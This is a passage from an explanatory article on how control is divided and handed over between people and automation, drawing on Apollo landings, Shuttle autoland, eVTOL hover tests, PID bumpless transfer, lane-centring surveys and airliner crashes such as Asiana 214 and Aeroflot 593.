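2. The computer converts the stick's position into a target rate of rotation, up to 20 degrees per second. The conversion follows a curve that makes small movements gentle. In the formula that Kramer and colleagues used to imitate it, pushing the stick halfway commands only about 28 per cent of the maximum rate.
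3. The autopilot subtracts the measured rate from the target and fires thrusters to close the gap. Two thrusters could bring the craft to its maximum rate in about 4.7 seconds, and four in about 2.2.
4. When the rates match, the thrusters stop. There is no air to slow the craft, so it keeps turning.
5. The commander lets go and the spring centres the stick. The target rate is now zero, so the autopilot fires thrusters the other way.
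6. When the rate is within about 0.3 degrees per second of the target, the autopilot begins holding the attitude. It allows an error of about 0.3 degrees before it fires a correction.

The craft stays at whatever tilt the commander leaves it, so it keeps accelerating sideways until the commander levels it. Armstrong used only part of the available range; the fastest rotation Bossart and colleagues found in P66 was 6.15 degrees per second.

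Moving the landing site in P64 was a much shallower command, which left the commander no integrations to manage. Bailey and colleagues report that every landing crew after Apollo 11 moved the site at least once, and one crew moved it 18 times.

Crews did not use the two deeper modes for landing. In pulse mode, Ragsdale explains, each movement of the stick out of its detent fired the thrusters once, for the shortest possible time. In direct mode, they fired for as long as the stick was out. If a pulse lasted 14 milliseconds, the shortest firing that Bossart and colleagues describe, two thrusters would have changed the rate of rotation by about 0.06 degrees per second. That is useful for fine adjustments in orbit but far too slow for avoiding a crater.

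In docking simulations by Bailey and colleagues, pulse control went badly when the craft approached at 0.5 feet per second, five times the Shuttle's usual speed. Pilots who controlled rotation by hand, in a craft that turned whenever it slid sideways, generally rated pulse control 10, the worst rating. With attitude hold, most could dock within the required limits. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how direct the command was, because attitude hold also gave pilots three fewer motions to control.

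### Manual control that depends on software

Armstrong's stick worked through the autopilot, so an autopilot failure would have disabled his manual control too. The stick did protect him against the guidance choosing a bad landing site, which was its purpose. Cheatham and Hackler (1964) explain in *Handling Qualities for Pilot Control of Apollo Lunar-Landing Spacecraft* that the crew would be able to take over so that their judgement could help avoid obstructions and find a good site.

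Protection against an autopilot failure came from the lunar module's second, simpler computer, the Abort Guidance System, which a different contractor had developed to avoid duplicating errors. It could also provide rate-command attitude-hold. Ragsdale reports that it took over attitude control during Apollo 11 when the main system lost track of the craft's orientation on the way back to the command module. But it was not accurate enough to support a landing, so if the main computer had failed during the descent, the crew would have had to return to orbit.

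Direct control of the thrusters can protect against an autopilot failure if its wiring bypasses the failed computer. But the pilot then has to manage four integrations, probably without warning and with little recent practice. For a craft near the ground, a second autopilot built independently of the first is likely better protection, with direct control as a last resort.

A designer can check which failures a manual control protects against by listing every component on the path from the person's hand to the actuator. NASA's manual control requirement keeps the flight control system on that path, so a lander could meet the requirement and still leave its crew unable to control the vehicle if the flight control software failed.

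### Shallower commands for a new lander

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a shallower command would make a lunar landing easier. Eleven pilots, including two who had flown the Apollo lunar module, flew a simulated lander from 500 feet to touchdown. The lander started 250 feet to one side of the landing point, and its thrusters could turn it only 15 per cent as strongly as Apollo's.

The pilots flew with Apollo's rate command and with a velocity command. In the velocity mode, each click of a hand controller changed the horizontal speed by 10 per cent or 1 foot per second, whichever was greater. A click changed the speed by 6 feet per second when the craft was moving at 60, and by 1 foot per second near the landing point.

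Velocity command received mostly ratings of 1 to 3, the range NASA requires. It was significantly better than rate command, as the count of integrations predicts. Pilots could also fly it without guidance cues, which was very difficult with rate command. Accuracy and propellant use were about the same for both.

NASA's *Lunar Lander Handling Qualities* also reports tests of special modes that changed how directly pilots controlled the lander during the final vertical descent. One moved the landing point 5 feet per click. These modes did not improve the ratings, and pilots did not like switching to them.

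Bailey and colleagues had decided against testing a velocity command for their own simulated lander because they considered it too complicated. They pointed out that weak gravity forces the craft to tilt steeply. Accelerating sideways at 1 metre per second squared takes a tilt of about 6 degrees on Earth but 32 degrees on the Moon. A pilot who had asked only for a change of speed might not know whether such a tilt was normal or a fault, so the craft would need elaborate displays and alerts.

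A better display can also make a deeper command easier to use. Kramer and colleagues compared rate command with attitude command, using the green circle that shows where the craft will stop. Attitude command leaves one integration fewer, and earlier tests had favoured it when pilots followed needles that showed which attitude to fly. With the circle, the result reversed:

| Thruster strength (degrees per second squared) | Rate command | Attitude command |
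|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Mostly satisfactory | Needed improvement |
| 2.9 | Mostly satisfactory | Borderline |
| 1.1 | Median rating 4.25 | Median rating 8 |

One reason was that attitude command required the pilot to hold the stick against its spring for as long as the craft was speeding up or braking, and a moment's distraction could disturb the craft's path. The circle probably mattered too, because it spared pilots much of the anticipating that rate command normally requires. Only eight of the ten pilots flew with attitude command, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the two types of command.

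Rate command with the circle is a reasonable starting point for the new lander because it needs less software than velocity command. Velocity command is worth testing against it with the same display, since no experiment described here has made that comparison.

### NASA's 2025 hover tests

NASA has tested a similar choice for electric aircraft that take off vertically. In *Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts for a Lift Plus Cruise*, Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues (2025) studied an aircraft with eight lifting rotors and a separate propeller for forward flight. The pilot has to slow from forward flight to a hover just before landing.

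The study compared three versions of the controls. In AHA-0, the pilot slowed the aircraft, and below 10 knots the sticks commanded speed over the ground. AHA-1 had the same hover mode, but the automation slowed the aircraft at 2.5 knots per second and aligned its nose with its path. AHA-2 also slowed and aligned the aircraft automatically, but brought it to a hover over a target fixed to the ground, which the pilot could move with the sticks. Moving from AHA-1 to AHA-2 therefore changes the pilot's command from a speed to a destination.

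Eleven pilots, six of them test pilots, took part after a day's training in another simulator. Each pilot was to fly ten approaches with each version in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which moves the whole cockpit. The approaches varied in wind, including 17-knot tailwinds with gusts, and in steepness, which was 6 or 12 degrees. In four of the ten approaches, the aircraft began in cloud and came out at 250 feet.

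| | AHA-0 | AHA-1 | AHA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows the aircraft | Pilot | Automation | Automation |
| What the sticks command in the hover | Speed | Speed | Target position |
| Overshoot of the landing area, leaving out outliers | Over 20 feet in some conditions | Within 20 feet | Within 10 feet |
| Time in the hover before touchdown | Often over 30 seconds | About half the runs took 15 to 30 seconds | Never over 30 seconds |

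AHA-2 also generally landed closest to the target, and its results varied least with the wind and the steepness of the approach. The pilots hardly touched the throttle towards the end. Ten of the eleven pilots preferred AHA-2.

The automation did not help with everything. Altitude errors during the approach depended more on the pilots' individual technique than on which version they flew. On steep approaches out of cloud with a tailwind, at least half the pilots braked harder than the comfort limit in all three versions because they had little time to slow down.

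Lombaerts and colleagues acknowledge that the group was too small for a full statistical analysis. They also warn that the extra information AHA-2 required on the cockpit displays could make a busy pilot less aware of other aircraft. Still, AHA-2's advantage over AHA-1 is good evidence for letting pilots command a destination when they already know where they want to land. It is weaker evidence for doing so in a lunar lander, whose pilot may still be looking for a safe place.

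### Limits on what the person can command

Automation can also restrict a person's commands. This is called envelope protection, after the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely. Kaneshige, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Simplified Vehicle Control Concept for a Lift Plus Cruise eVTOL Vehicle*, give the rule for the aircraft in the hover tests. In simplified form, the fastest that the pilot can bank further is:

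(*φ*max − *φ*) / *τ*

Here *φ* is the current bank angle, *φ*max is the largest angle allowed and *τ* is a time constant. With a limit of 30 degrees and a time constant of 2 seconds, a pilot whose aircraft is banked at 10 degrees can roll further at up to 10 degrees per second. At 28 degrees, the maximum rate falls to 1 degree per second, so the aircraft approaches the limit smoothly.

The best-known example is on Airbus airliners, beginning with the A320. In normal operation, the flight computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them.

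The argument for firm limits is that a pilot in an emergency has no time to judge the margin. With the Airbus system, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will keep the wings from stalling.

One argument for an override is that the measurements may be wrong. In 2008, the computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, reacted to false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow and pitched the aircraft down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Another is that damaging the aircraft can be better than losing it. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled out of a dive over the Pacific at about five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings, but they landed safely. A firm limit of 2.5 times gravity might have prevented that recovery, although protection against steep banks might have prevented the dive.

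Whether the person can override a limit should depend on what happens when it is exceeded. A stalled wing produces less lift, so a pilot rarely gains anything by exceeding the stall limit. That limit can be firm as long as the crew can switch it off when the sensors fail. A limit on structural load protects against damage that a pilot might sensibly accept, so an override makes more sense there.

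The cap on the new lander's tilt is closer to the second kind. With 20 per cent spare thrust, the cap would be somewhat below 34 degrees. At 45 degrees and full thrust, the craft would accelerate sideways 28 per cent faster than at 34, but it would also begin to sink. After three seconds it would be about 1.1 metres lower and descending 0.7 metres per second faster. A pilot at 100 metres could accept that to avoid a boulder, but at 5 metres it could cause a crash. The designer could let the pilot exceed the cap at height and enforce it near the ground.

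## Taking control of one part and giving it back

A pilot who wants to steer a lander around a boulder first has to take control of the tilt from the computer, and may want to give it back afterwards. The designer has to decide which action starts the handover, what the automation does while the pilot controls the tilt, and how the automation gets control back.

Designers have made these choices differently, even for systems that do the same job. The car entries in the table below describe four driver-assistance systems as they worked in 2023 and early 2024. They come from *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the survey behind it, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). Lane centring is automatic steering that keeps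 a car in the middle of its lane.

| System | What starts the handover | What the automation does meanwhile | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar module in P64 | Commander switches to attitude hold | Keeps the throttle on its original plan | Commander switches back |
| Lunar module in P66, Apollo 11 | Commander also clicks the descent-rate switch | Holds the commander's descent rate | No way back to the automatic landing |
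| Space Shuttle in orbit | Pilot moves the stick out of its central zone | Holds the attitude when the stick is centred | Crew restarts the automatic manoeuvre |
| All four cars | Driver presses the accelerator | Gives way for the moment | Automatically, when the driver releases the pedal |
| All four cars | Driver presses the brake | Switches off completely | Driver switches it on again |
| Ford and Nissan | Driver steers within the lane | Keeps lane centring on | Nothing to restart |
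| General Motors | Driver steers within the lane | Stops lane centring | Automatically, after the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering |
| Tesla | Driver steers within the lane | Stops lane centring | Driver switches it on again |

### What starts a handover

A switch makes the person's intention clear, but the person has to find the switch. Applying force to the control is faster, since a startled driver will grab the wheel anyway, but people also touch controls by accident.

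In March 1982, on the Space Shuttle's third flight, STS-3, the craft was turning automatically to the attitude it needed for re-entry when the commander bumped the stick. According to the *STS-3 GNC Post Flight Report* (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control), the stick was out of its central zone by 0.2 degrees for one computer cycle. That was enough to switch the autopilot to manual, and the craft stopped turning.

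The two astronauts apparently did not notice for four or five minutes. Their display showed the craft's attitude relative to the Earth below. On such a display, a craft that holds still relative to the stars appears to rotate by about 4 degrees a minute in a 90-minute orbit, so the automatic turn seemed to be continuing. The engineers warned that this way of taking over might cause a severe problem on a later mission.

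A designer can reduce accidental takeovers by requiring a harder or longer push, but either one delays a deliberate takeover. Half a second would not have mattered in orbit, but a car at 60 miles per hour travels 13 metres in that time. The threshold should depend on how quickly the person may need control. The system should also clearly signal every switch and record what triggered it. Earlier in the same flight, the crew had switched to manual partway through another manoeuvre, and the engineers could not tell from the data whether the crew had meant to.

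The automation can also prompt the person to take over, which suits planned changes and faults that it can detect. But the person may be slow to respond, so the automation has to keep control until the person accepts, or bring the system to a safe state. In a partial handover, the request should also name the part, because a driver who hears only "take over" may use the pedals as well as the wheel.

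Whatever the trigger, the computer receives only an electrical signal, which can be false. Eyles recounts that on Apollo 14 the lunar module's abort switch was sending a false signal that could have ended the landing. The crew typed 61 keystrokes to make the software ignore the switch, by treating an abort as already in progress, and then to restore the normal settings.

A false signal does more harm when one switch disconnects several functions. Before Apollo 13, the landing software ended automatic guidance altogether if the throttle was on manual or appeared to be. A fault in the throttle switch could have disabled automatic steering too. Programmers removed that rule, which let an astronaut work the throttle while the computer steered.

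The same principle applies to a car's brake pedal. Taking over one function should leave the other running unless the two are strongly coupled. In all four cars, however, braking switches off the steering support as well as the speed control. This makes some sense because a driver who brakes has often seen a danger that the automation missed. But a driver who only wants to slow down a little also loses the steering support and has to notice that it has gone.

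### Returning control without a jump

Suppose a person has been setting a valve by hand and now switches its control loop back to automatic. If the controller calculates a different opening from the one the person set, the valve will jump. Bumpless transfer means switching without that jump.

The controller here is the same kind as in the cruise control example. Its output *u* is:

*u* = *K* × *e* + *I*

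*K* sets how strongly the controller reacts, *e* is the gap between the setpoint and the measured value, and *I* is the part that has built up over time. At the moment of switching, the person's output and the gap are both known. The only thing that the software can adjust freely is *I*, so it sets:

*I* = *u*manual − *K* × *e*

With the valve at 40 per cent under the person's control, a *K* of 2 and a gap of 5, *I* has to be 40 − 2 × 5, or 30. The controller's first output is then 10 + 30, or 40 per cent, so the valve stays where it is. If the software had kept an old *I* of 10 from the last time the loop was automatic, the first output would have been 10 + 10, and the valve would have dropped to 20 per cent at once.

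Letting the controller keep adding up the gap while the person has control can be worse. If *I* grows by 0.1 each second for every unit of the gap, a gap of 5 adds 30 in a minute. If *I* started at the correct value of 30, it would reach 60, and switching back would suddenly open the valve to 70 per cent. The usual remedy is to keep recalculating *I* from the person's output while the loop is on manual, so that it is right whenever the person switches back.

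#### What to do with the setpoint

Matching the output prevents a jump, but the valve can still move afterwards. With a gap of 5, *I* grows by 0.5 a second once the loop is automatic. If the gap persists, the valve will be at 45 per cent after ten seconds. The controller is moving the process back toward its old setpoint, which the person may have had good reason to abandon.

The alternative is to change the setpoint to the present measured value. The gap is then zero, *I* is 40, and the valve stays at 40 per cent until something else changes. In McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky estimates that when people in his company's plants say "bumpless transfer", they include this step 99 per cent of the time. McMillan, a specialist in process control, argues that every loop must switch without a jump whatever its setpoint, but that resetting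 the setpoint is a separate choice that depends on the process and its operators.

Suppose a driver with cruise control set to 65 miles per hour brakes to 50 for roadworks. Pressing "set" makes 50 the new setpoint, and the car holds its speed. Pressing "resume" restores 65, and the car speeds up. If the roadworks continue for another mile, "resume" is the wrong choice, even if the throttle does not jump. When a driver accelerates briefly to pass a lorry, the old setpoint is usually still right, and all four cars return to it when the driver releases the accelerator.

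A person or a program can move the setpoint back later, but doing it in one step makes the output jump again. In the valve example, raising the setpoint by 5 immediately adds 2 × 5, or 10 per cent, to the output. McMillan notes that the jump is desirable in some chemical plants because it brings the process to its new target sooner. He recommends limiting how fast the output can change where a jump would disturb other equipment or alarm the operators.

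#### The loops that stayed on

A partial handover also affects the loops that the automation keeps. In the first worked example of coupled loops, the gain of loop 1 falls from 2 to 1.5 when the person gives loop 2 back, no matter how smoothly loop 2 starts. A test of the return therefore has to record the retained loops as well as the one being returned.

Pilots can also prevent the jump by eye. On the first Shuttle flight, Ragsdale writes, the thrusters began to cycle at about 20 times the speed of sound, during the first roll reversal (a change of bank from one side to the other). John Young, the commander, took over to stop the cycling and flew the reversals by hand for the rest of the entry. After each one, he waited until the guidance needles were centred before returning to automatic. The needles showed the difference between the craft's attitude and the commanded attitude, so centring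 them brought *e* close to zero.

### The third Shuttle landing

There can also be a jump when automation hands control to a person. One aim of STS-3 was to test the Shuttle's automatic landing system, autoland, closer to the ground than before. Jack Lousma, the commander, was to let it fly most of the approach and then land by hand.

The flight recordings do not support Ragsdale's claim that autoland flew the craft to about 125 feet and that switching to manual then "produced a severe pilot induced oscillation", meaning a swing that the pilot's own corrections keep going. NASA's *Preliminary Analysis of STS-3 Entry Flight Data* (1982) puts the switch at about 150 feet and 280 knots, and reports no apparent tendency to oscillate between then and touchdown. The Shuttle's software for keeping small oscillations from growing did very little during those seconds.

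The other accounts differ on the height. NASA's *Space Shuttle Automatic Landing Capabilities* (1992), an entry in its lessons database, gives the scheduled takeover height as 125 feet, which may be where Ragsdale's figure comes from. AmericaSpace's *‘Just Unreal What It Had Done’* (2017) gives 500 feet. The recordings are the best evidence because engineers analysed them within months of the flight.

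#### What happened at the switch

When Lousma took over, the Shuttle was still levelling off from its steep glide. Autoland was commanding 1.2 g, which meant about 1.2 times the lift needed to support the craft. When manual control began, the command fell to 1.0 g. Ragsdale describes the Shuttle's manual mode as a rate-command attitude-hold system. Such a system holds the craft's attitude when the stick is centred, which ends the pull-up and probably explains the drop.

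The missing 0.2 g is about 2 metres per second squared, so each second that the pilot did not replace it would have added about 2 metres per second to the descent rate autoland intended. Lousma made a small nose-up correction, pushed over slightly to regain the path and then did little for about two seconds before touchdown. The craft landed very firmly at 225 knots, about 40 knots faster than planned.

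The most alarming moment came after touchdown, when Lousma pulled back on the stick to keep the nose wheel off the runway as the craft slowed through 190 knots. The nose began to rise and he released the stick, but the elevators, the control surfaces on the wings that pitch the craft, moved too slowly and took 1.8 seconds to stop the rise. The nose then fell, and the nose wheel hit the ground even though he pulled the stick fully back. In its flight analysis, NASA attributed this almost entirely to the limit on how fast the elevators could move. According to AmericaSpace, Gordon Fullerton, the pilot in the other seat, blamed the sensitivity of the stick, which did not suit a craft with its wheels on the ground.

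Ragsdale may be remembering that rise and fall of the nose, or an oscillation on an earlier flight. Smith's *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (1981) describes oscillations in pitch and roll near touchdown on the last free flight of the Shuttle's approach and landing tests, before any Shuttle had been to space.

The flight also included a partial handover that the Shuttle rules described earlier would not have allowed. During the approach, the crew switched the speedbrake to manual and closed it while pitch and everything else stayed automatic. Either the rule against this came later or it had exceptions.

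#### The trouble with taking over late

According to the 1992 entry, Lousma had trouble getting "into the loop" when he took over, although the craft was at the right speed and on the right path. He knew that the takeover was coming. Lack of recent practice was not the cause, because he had flown the craft by hand in the turn towards the runway before he engaged autoland for the final approach. The entry adds that pilots might expect such trouble in the last few thousand feet, where the Shuttle went through a complicated series of pull-ups.

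The late switch made a good landing less likely, though one landing is not enough to prove that it caused the hard touchdown. Within seconds, the pilot had to work out how much the automation was pulling, replace that pull and judge the height. Charles Bolden, an astronaut who had worked on autoland, says his team had advised against a last-moment takeover.

Armstrong's handover was much easier than Lousma's. Armstrong took over attitude control 152 seconds before touchdown, after trying out the controls for ten seconds at about 5,000 feet, and the computer kept control of the throttle. Lousma took over pitch control in the middle of a pull-up.

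The engineers who analysed the flight were more worried about an unplanned takeover. If autoland became the normal way to land and failed below 200 feet, a pilot might have to take over without warning, possibly on their first landing outside a simulator. The engineers doubted that the Shuttle handled well enough for this. The 1992 entry recommended developing the automatic system until it could bring the craft to a stop on the runway. The Shuttle programme instead had pilots take manual control high above the runway on later flights. Both approaches avoid a planned handover during the pull-up.

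A designer can apply this by setting a latest point for a planned handover. That point should fall before any manoeuvre the person would have to continue and leave enough time for the person's control to be useful. In the proposed lunar lander, moving 75 metres sideways with a 10-degree tilt takes about 32 seconds. A pilot who takes control of the tilt with ten seconds left has too little time to move the landing point far, but can still disturb the landing.

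If the person must take over in the middle of a manoeuvre, the first manual command should continue what the automation was doing. On the Shuttle, that would have meant starting at 1.2 g and fading to the stick's command over a second or two. This is dangerous if the pilot is taking over to stop a wrong manoeuvre, so moving the stick against the automation should cancel the fade at once.

### Returning from P66

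During P64, Armstrong could switch from automatic to attitude hold and back. But once he clicked the descent-rate switch and entered P66, Ragsdale writes, he could not return to P65, the automatic landing. If dust had hidden the ground in the last few metres, he could not have used the computer to stop the craft's sideways drift and lower it.

A later version of P66 gave commanders part of that ability. According to Eyles, if the crew switched attitude control back to automatic, the guidance would tilt the craft to cancel its horizontal velocity. The program did not steer back to the original landing site, which the commander had presumably rejected. As in the valve example, the loop had a setpoint, which was now zero horizontal speed.

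Stopping is a sensible target only if the pilot knows where the craft will stop. If it brakes with a 10-degree tilt on the Moon, its deceleration is about 0.29 metres per second squared. Leaving out the time it takes to tilt, the stopping distance from a speed *v* is:

*d* = *v*² / (2 × 0.29)

The craft needs about 16 metres to stop from 3 metres per second and about 62 metres from 6 metres per second, because doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A pilot looking at a field of boulders would find this distance hard to judge by eye.

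John Young, who later commanded Apollo 16 and the first Shuttle flight, suggested a display to solve the problem. It would give the commander a viewing angle for the window scale, as in P64, but for the spot the craft would end up hovering over if the commander switched to automatic at that instant. The commander could steer until a clear patch of ground lined up with the angle, and then switch.

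The prediction would be accurate only if the computer responded immediately. Parts of P66 ran once a second and others once every two seconds. At 6 metres per second, a craft travels 12 metres in two seconds, which could put it back among the boulders. Eyles and his colleagues wrote a version that checked the switch every quarter of a second, which cut the possible error from this delay to 1.5 metres. The new version also responded faster to the descent-rate switch.

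Eyles reports that astronauts could land very precisely with this version in a simulator, but gives no figures. It never flew because NASA had decided that Apollo 17 would be the last landing, and the board in charge of the software did not want major changes for so few missions.

Young's idea is still a good one for new landers, and it would be easy to add to a modern display. The green circle that Kramer and colleagues tested shows where a craft will stop if the pilot keeps flying it, while Young's display would show where it will stop if the pilot hands control back to the automation. The two spots can differ because the automation may brake harder or more gently than the pilot. A lander could show both, or the designer could make the automation brake by the same rule the circle assumes, so that one mark is enough.

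### When the driver and the car turn the same wheel

So far, each part has had one controller at a time. Lane centring makes that difficult, because the driver's hands and the car's motor turn the same steering wheel. The designer can make the motor either stay on or switch off when the driver pushes against it.

A simple model shows what happens if it stays on. Suppose the motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle *θ*m, with stiffness *k*m, and the driver's arms act like another that pulls it towards *θ*d, with stiffness *k*d. The wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

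*θ* = (*k*d × *θ*d + *k*m × *θ*m) / (*k*d + *k*m)

When the driver steers toward 6 degrees and the motor toward 0, the wheel settles at 4 degrees if the driver's arms are twice as stiff as the motor. The driver feels the difference as a force and can push harder to reach 6. If the motor is twice as stiff as the arms, the wheel moves only 2 degrees, and the car seems to be working against the driver. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues report complaints of this kind about some cars.

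Switching off the steering motor can produce a bump like the one in the valve. If the motor is holding the wheel at 4 degrees while the driver pushes towards 6, and it suddenly switches off, the wheel jumps 2 degrees before the driver can relax. Some manufacturers avoid this by making the motor resist strongly at first and then quickly reducing its force as the driver keeps turning. The force should also return gradually when the driver stops pushing.

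#### Two designs for the same nudge

A driver overtaking a lorry may want to move to the far side of the lane for a few seconds. In the Ford and Nissan systems that IIHS tested, lane centring stays on and lets the driver choose the car's position in the lane. In the General Motors and Tesla systems, the same movement stops lane centring.

The argument for switching off is that it prevents mode confusion. If the automatic steering switches off whenever the driver steers, the motor cannot turn the wheel when the driver thinks the system is off. But this works only if drivers know the rule, and most owners in the IIHS survey did not. After watching a video of a driver moving from one side of the lane to the other, most owners of all four makes said their own system would stay on. A Tesla driver who believes this might steer away from a lorry, let go of the wheel and expect the car to stay in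 its lane.

Leaving lane centring on matches what people already expect and may also encourage them to keep their hands on the wheel. In earlier studies that Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues review, drivers whose hands were already on the wheel tended to respond sooner and with smaller corrections. Drivers who had been using the automation hands-free drifted further from the middle of the lane when they intervened.

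#### The survey of 1,260 owners

The survey covered about 315 owners of each make and tested whether their habits differed between the two designs. To qualify, owners had to drive at least once a week, use the system at least sometimes, and find three pieces of information on a picture of the dashboard.

Each owner watched three videos of a car of the same make driving itself along a motorway. In one, the road was empty. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that were driving along the line between the lanes. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, the owners said what they would do with their hands and whether they would steer.

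Compared with owners of the systems that switch off, owners of the systems that stay on were 40 per cent less likely to say they would drive with no hands when the pickup was on the line, and 48 per cent less likely when it was swerving. These estimates are rough, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 9 to 61 per cent and 22 to 67 per cent. On the empty road, the two groups were almost equally likely to say this. Owners of the systems that stay on were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 36 per cent on the empty road, 26 per cent with the pickup on the line and 29 per cent with it swerving.

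The percentages sound larger than the numbers of people behind them, because few owners of any make said they would drive with no hands:

| Share who would have no hands on the wheel | Tesla | General Motors | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Pickup on the line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Pickup swerving | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

With the pickup swerving, the two designs differ by about 5 owners in every 100. Much of that difference comes from Nissan, while Ford is only slightly below Tesla. From the empty road to the swerving pickup, the share with no hands on the wheel fell from 11 to 7 per cent among Ford owners but rose by two points among Tesla and General Motors owners. There would be less reason to expect these opposite shifts if the designs merely attracted different kinds of driver. However, two points is only about six people in each group.

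The survey cannot show that the design caused the difference. People watched a video and said what they would do, but they may act differently on the road. The owners had also chosen their cars, so cautious people may have bought one make more than another. The researchers allowed for how often people normally drove hands-free and how they would steer without the system, which only partly accounts for these differences between owners.

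The explanation is uncertain too. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be less willing to step in if doing so switches the system off, because repeatedly restarting it is a nuisance. But most owners of systems that switch off believed that theirs stayed on. Mueller's explanation could still be right, because people can learn to avoid a nuisance without being able to describe what causes it. An experiment that gave the same drivers both designs in the same car would test it better. It should also vary the motor's resistance, since the survey did not measure that and researchers do not know how it affects drivers' willingness to steer.

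For now, it is better to leave lane centring on during small corrections, provided that the motor gives way easily. The driver in the opening example has to steer around debris, which takes more than a small correction. If the car has to leave its lane, lane centring should yield completely and stay off until the driver asks for it or has settled in a lane again. The cruise control can keep holding the speed throughout, unless the driver touches the brake.

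## Making clear who controls what

In the IIHS survey, most owners of cars whose lane centring switches off when the driver steers believed that it stayed on. Dividing control makes such mode confusion more likely because the person has more to keep track of. With one switch for all the automation, a person only has to remember whether it is on. An aircraft with separate automatic control of pitch, roll and thrust has eight on/off combinations, and a single light marked "autopilot" cannot show which one is in use. The pilot also has to know what target each part is holding, and whether a part that is switched on is actually controlling anything.

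A false belief about one part can make a sensible action dangerous. Easing back the throttles slows the aircraft if the autopilot is holding altitude, but makes it descend if the autopilot has stopped doing so.

In three airliner crashes, the crew believed that automation was controlling something that nobody and nothing was controlling:

| | Asiana 214 (2013) | Aeroflot 593 (1994) | Eastern 401 (1972) |
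|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew controlled | Pitch and roll, by hand | Roll, without knowing it | Thrust, and pitch whenever someone pushed the control column |
| What the automation controlled | Nothing, although the autothrottle was on | Altitude and thrust | Heading, and keeping the attitude steady |
| What the crew believed | The autothrottle was holding the speed | The autopilot was flying the whole aircraft | The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet |
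| What the displays showed | "HOLD" for the autothrottle, and a target of 137 knots | The autopilot modes selected earlier | An altitude light that had gone out, and a correct altimeter reading |
| What went uncontrolled | Speed | Bank angle | Altitude |

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was on but inactive

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only 33.5 hours of airline flying in the 777, with an instructor beside him. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), explains how he lost automatic speed control.

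The aircraft was too high, so he selected "flight level change", expecting a faster descent. In that mode, the autopilot and autothrottle take the aircraft to a selected altitude. He had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below it, so the automation started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves them where the pilot put them.

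The pilot thought he had the same division of control as Armstrong in P66, with the person controlling attitude and the machine controlling thrust. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he believed the autothrottle was "always working". He set a target of 137 knots, which stayed on the panel although no control loop was using it.

The display showed HOLD and highlighted the change for ten seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Neither pilot noticed, nor did a third pilot who was observing. The word may have made matters worse, because HOLD on the 777 means that the autothrottle is not holding the speed, whereas "altitude hold" means that the automation is holding the altitude.

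| Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 137 knots | Speed on target, but engines at 24 per cent when they should have been at about 56 |
| 219 feet | About 130 knots | Runway lights showed the aircraft far too low |
| Not given | 120 knots | Low-speed alert |
| About 90 feet | 110 to 114 knots | Instructor pushed the thrust levers forward |
| 39 feet | 103 knots | Stall warning |

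At 500 feet the speed matched the target, but only because it was falling through it. A pilot who glanced at the number could not have told whether the autothrottle was holding it there. As the aircraft sank, the pilot pulled the nose up. Lift at a given angle to the airflow is proportional to the square of the speed, so at 103 knots the wings produced only (103 / 137)², or 57 per cent, of the lift they would have produced at 137 knots.

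The low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact, and the instructor advanced the levers about four seconds later, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. The engines could not respond in time. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent first among the probable causes and listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing and Asiana had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. This complexity deserves more weight than that order suggests, because other pilots had the same false belief. Investigators found it among other Asiana pilots and instructors. Stephen Boyd of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told the accident hearing that an FAA test pilot had also expected the autothrottle to restore the speed during a test flight of the Boeing 787, which has a similar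 cockpit. Informa Markets reports that experienced 777 pilots called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change.

### Aeroflot 593: an autopilot that lost only its roll control

On 22 March 1994 an Airbus A310 was cruising over Siberia at night. Yaroslav Kudrinsky, one of its two captains, had let his 15-year-old son Eldar sit in the left pilot's seat. Kudrinsky turned the autopilot's heading knob so that the aircraft would bank while the boy held the control wheel.

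The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) uses the flight recorders, simulations and test flights to reconstruct what followed. The autopilot banked the aircraft 15 degrees to the right and then tried to reduce the bank. Eldar and the co-pilot were both holding their control wheels slightly to the right. When their combined force reached 11 to 13 kilograms, a safety mechanism disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft.

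The rest of the autopilot stayed on. No light or sound signalled the disconnection, and the display still showed the modes selected earlier. The co-pilot could have felt the resistance drop, but he was sharing the load with Eldar and may have thought the boy had moved. Kudrinsky was standing behind the seat, talking to his daughter.

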